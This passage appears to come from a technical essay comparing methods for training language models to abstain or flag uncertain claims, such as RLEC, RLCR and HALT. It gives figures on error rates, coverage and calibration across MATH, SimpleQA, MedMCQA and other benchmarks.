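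The program also rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, such as a different typesetting command for the same fraction. These made up 1.2% of the no-penalty model's replies and 0.4% at λ = 10. If they are counted as correct and the unreadable replies are left out, false answers fall from about 8.7% with no penalty to 2.3% at λ = 10. On these corrected figures, the λ = 10 model lost about four correct answers for each false one it avoided, and the threshold above which it beats the no-penalty model rises from 75% to about 80%. The λ = 1 model still looks good, with false answers falling from 8.7% to 4.9%.

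A model can also make fewer mistakes without abstaining. When Mohamadi and colleagues sampled 16 replies per problem from the no-penalty model and took the most common answer, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 8.9% and right answers rose by the same amount. The only drawback for users is that this takes sixteen times as much computation. Still, a single reply from the λ = 1 model scores higher at any threshold above about 57%, because it is wrong on only 6.3% of problems.

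### When two methods make equally few mistakes

Models with similar overall error rates can also differ greatly in usefulness. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on the same problems with RLCR, which rewards a truthful written confidence, and withheld its answers when its confidence was below the threshold for each penalty. At λ = 10, this model got 2.6% of problems wrong and the model trained directly at that penalty got 2.8% wrong. But the RLCR model answered only 42.7% of problems correctly, compared with 62.9% for the directly trained model. With one point for a correct answer and a loss of 10 points for a mistake, the RLCR model scored about 17 points per hundred problems and the directly trained model about 35.

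Much of RLCR's loss came from answers just under the cutoff. Raising the threshold from 83% (λ = 5) to 91% (λ = 10) made the filter withhold another 38 correct answers and 3 wrong ones per hundred problems. About 92% of these answers were right, so their reported confidence was slightly too low and the filter should have shown them. Showing them would have raised the score to about 23 points, still well below 35. The comparison favours direct training in one respect, because direct training used a separate model for each penalty, while RLCR used a single model for all of them.

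Choosing which questions to skip is harder when they test medical knowledge. On MedMCQA, the model trained at λ = 1 cut wrong answers from 49.9% to 21.9%, a far larger fall than on MATH. But abstaining at random equally often would have cut them to 26.8%, so random abstention explains about 82% of the fall, compared with 13% for the λ = 1 model on MATH. The medical model also lost 18 correct answers per hundred questions. Abstaining was still worthwhile at the model's 50% threshold, because it avoided 28 wrong answers per hundred.

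### Obscure facts

RLEC's score improved greatly on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of short questions about obscure facts. But its average overconfidence (AOC), the average shortfall from the stated threshold, was barely better than that of ordinary RLVR. The first three columns of figures below come from He and colleagues, and the last two are estimates calculated from those figures.

| Model | Training | Forced accuracy | AOC | Score | Estimated coverage | Estimated accuracy among answered questions |
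|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary RLVR | 5.2% | 0.389 | −0.213 | 56% | 7% |
| 4B | RLEC | 4.8% | 0.381 | −0.107 | 29% | 8% |
| 30B | Ordinary RLVR | 9.4% | 0.372 | −0.309 | 86% | 9% |
| 30B | RLEC | 8.3% | 0.368 | −0.132 | 38% | 9% |

The estimates depend on the models' accuracy falling below practically every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those nine thresholds average 0.5, so subtracting the average shortfall from 0.5 gives the average accuracy. The score at each threshold t is coverage multiplied by (accuracy − t), so dividing the total loss by the total shortfall gives an average coverage weighted toward high thresholds.

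By these estimates, RLEC cut wrong answers from roughly 78 to 35 per hundred questions at 30B, and from about 52 to 27 at 4B. But the remaining answers were hardly more reliable. The 30B model was right about 9% of the time when it chose to answer and 8% when it had to answer everything, so it did little better than if it had abstained at random. A user who asked for 90% confidence got fewer false answers but still couldn't trust the answers the model gave.

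AOC doesn't reflect the improvement because it doesn't account for how often a model answers. Suppose a model answers every question on a hard test and is right 5% of the time. It meets the threshold at t = 0 and falls short by 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.85 at the other nine thresholds, which gives an AOC of 0.405. Now suppose the model abstains on everything whenever t is 0.1 or more. That would be sensible if it can't tell which 5% it knows, and it would give no false answers at those thresholds. But He and colleagues set accuracy to zero when a model answers nothing, so its AOC would rise to 0.45, which is a worse score than it gets by always answering.

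RLCR at 4B, for example, had the highest AOC of the three methods on SimpleQA-Verified (0.396) and the best score (−0.094). The score is the better guide here, and by that measure all three methods did worse than a model that always abstains.

He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions to missing knowledge, which they say leaves less room for a threshold to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. Missing knowledge explains why the model gives few correct answers, but not why the 30B model still answered more than a third of the questions. If its confidence had reflected the missing knowledge, it would have abstained on nearly all of them at high thresholds.

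The results are more encouraging on AA-Omniscience, whose factual questions are somewhat easier for these models. RLEC lowered AOC from 0.292 to 0.259 at 4B, and by more at 30B. A similar but rougher estimate puts the 30B model's accuracy at about 30% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 20% when it had to answer every question. At high thresholds, the RLEC model seems to have answered only a fifth to a quarter of the questions, while the ordinary model answered more than four fifths. The RLEC model's score was −0.015, almost as good as always abstaining, and rose to 0.003 when He and colleagues gave it more room to reason in training and testing. So RLEC taught the model to be somewhat selective about which of these questions it answered, but most of the fall in wrong answers still came from answering fewer questions.

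### Models already in public use

None of the commercial models in these studies is known to have been trained on stated thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google used reinforcement learning to train o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the reward functions are undocumented. Outside researchers can test how such models behave but can't tell from those tests which reward produced the behavior.

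In their tests of 11 leading models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated penalties generally had little effect on the models' answers. The one clear exception was on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% when a mistake lost 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. As these models abstained more, they gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. On the MedQA medical questions, none of the 11 models chose "I don't know" at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong.

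Wu and colleagues asked several commercial models to give a confidence figure with each answer to SimpleQA, the older version of the obscure-facts test. The table shows what happens if software withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 50%. The third column gives the number of wrong answers withheld minus the number of right answers withheld. The figures in that column and the points come from the published rates.

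| Model | Forced accuracy | Wrong minus right answers withheld, per 100 questions | Points at t = 0.5, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 29.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 30.8% | 35.0 | −3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.9% | 24.5 | −15.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 31.2 | −27.6 |

GPT-5 would be wrong on 56% of the questions if it answered them all, and on at most 27% with the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro can answer more of the questions correctly, but its confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to give at this cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning gained the most from the filter but still lost points overall, because it could answer fewer of the questions correctly.

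All six models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. But the table shows why a drop in hallucination rate between releases is hard to interpret by itself. The newer model might know more, judge its own answers better, or decline more often. Readers could distinguish these causes if developers published coverage and forced accuracy alongside the error rate.

### Questions with no answer

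Many training sets include questions that nobody could answer as asked, because they rest on a false premise or lack necessary information. RLEC's training data, for example, include HotpotQA questions with the relevant paragraphs removed. Learning to decline such questions would also reduce false answers to ordinary questions if it taught the model to notice when it doesn't know the answer.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gives reason to doubt that it does. He tested whether the signals that identify unanswerable questions also identify wrong answers to answerable ones, without training any model to abstain. He used five open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and gave each up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. For every question, he recorded the probability the model assigned to its own answer and the model's internal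 activity just before it answered, then trained simple classifiers on each kind of signal. The table gives the range of AUC across the five models.

| Signal | Separating right answers from wrong ones | Separating answerable from unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The probability of the answer predicted fairly well whether it was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer. The classifier that detected unanswerable questions gave nearly the same rating to questions the model got right and questions it got wrong.

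The labels could have caused this, because they trained the classifier to group answerable questions together whether the model got them right or wrong. Wagner therefore retrained it without the questions the model got wrong. It still grouped those questions with the ones the model got right, and separated them from the unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.70.

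A model can therefore improve on a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions without making fewer mistakes on the answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 63 of 150 answerable questions right (42%) and 87 wrong. If it also answered all 150 unanswerable questions, it would give 237 replies it shouldn't have given. If it instead declined every unanswerable question and no others, that number would fall by 63% to 87, but its error rate on answerable questions would stay at 58%.

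The near-perfect detection on SelfAware is partly an artefact, because its unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum, some of which contain a false assumption. Both kinds of question in CREPE come from the same source, and there the classifier trained on internal activity reached only 0.69 to 0.73, while the one trained on the probability of the answer was close to chance.

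The CREPE results are another example of more caution without better selection. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly objected to a false assumption. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it objected to 74% of the questions that contained one and also to 57% of those that didn't. Using the classifier to decide which questions got that instruction reduced the figures to 42% and 14%. The model's explicit objections to false assumptions could also be wrong. An automatic comparison with reference corrections confirmed only 53% of them, although it probably missed some correct ones because of their wording.

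Wagner also tested a policy with two cutoffs, which answers only if the question seems answerable and the answer seems likely to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this policy kept 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test set, while a cutoff on the answer's probability alone kept 5. A learned score that combined the two signals kept 13. All three policies met the same limits of answering at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and showing at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. The second limit is very loose, but the test sets were too small to certify a stricter one.

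These results concern what simple classifiers can extract from untrained models, so they don't settle what training would do. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use both signals. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with unanswerable questions and one without, and compare their errors on answerable questions at equal coverage. In RLEC's training, missing paragraphs often gave a visible reason to abstain, and its selection on SimpleQA-Verified was poor. This fits the idea that the two skills are separate, but there are other possible explanations, including the change of subject.

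### Flagging claims within an answer

In a long answer, a model can be cautious about individual statements. HALT trained models to leave out or mark the parts they were likely to get wrong. Wu and colleagues had their model solve a maths problem in private, then write the solution as a series of claims, each with a confidence figure and a short explanation of any doubt. Software highlights the claims whose confidence is below t rather than deleting them, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones.

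The training data labeled only the final answer as right or wrong, so the researchers had to combine the confidence figures into one for the whole solution. They tried both multiplying the figures and taking the lowest. Multiplication can hide overconfidence. Ten claims at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be about right for a solution that is probably wrong, even though 80% is far too high for each claim. Taking the lowest figure encourages the model to identify the step most likely to be wrong.

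GPT-5 judged whether each claim was correct. The table gives the results on BeyondAIME, the hard mathematics set. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the number of false claims flagged at t = 0.5 minus the number of true claims flagged.

| Model | Claims judged correct | AUC | Calibration error | False minus true claims flagged, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.5 |
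| Trained, confidence figures multiplied | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.311 | 2.9 |
| Trained, lowest figure used | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.258 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.601 | 0.210 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.0 |

Training with the lowest figure made the flags much more informative, but the share of all claims judged correct, flagged or not, fell slightly from 55.8% to 53.7%. If flagged claims score zero, and unflagged claims gain a point when true and lose a point when false, the score rises from 12 to 15 points per hundred claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags gave no net benefit at this threshold, but only 11% of its claims were false, so its unflagged solutions were still far more accurate than the small model's flagged ones.

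The PPO critic did well as a confidence score for whole answers but didn't work for individual claims. Wu and colleagues found that its prediction dropped when the model ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it. The critic estimates whether the solution will succeed from that point on, not whether the current step is true.

All the claim-level figures depend on GPT-5's judgment. It was given the correct final answer but had to check the steps itself, on a problem set of which it solves only 68%. It may also have judged steps more strictly when the solution's final answer was wrong. If so, a model that lowered its confidence throughout its failed solutions would appear to have identified the false claims in them. Marking a sample by hand, with the final answer hidden, would show how much of the improvement comes from locating the errors.
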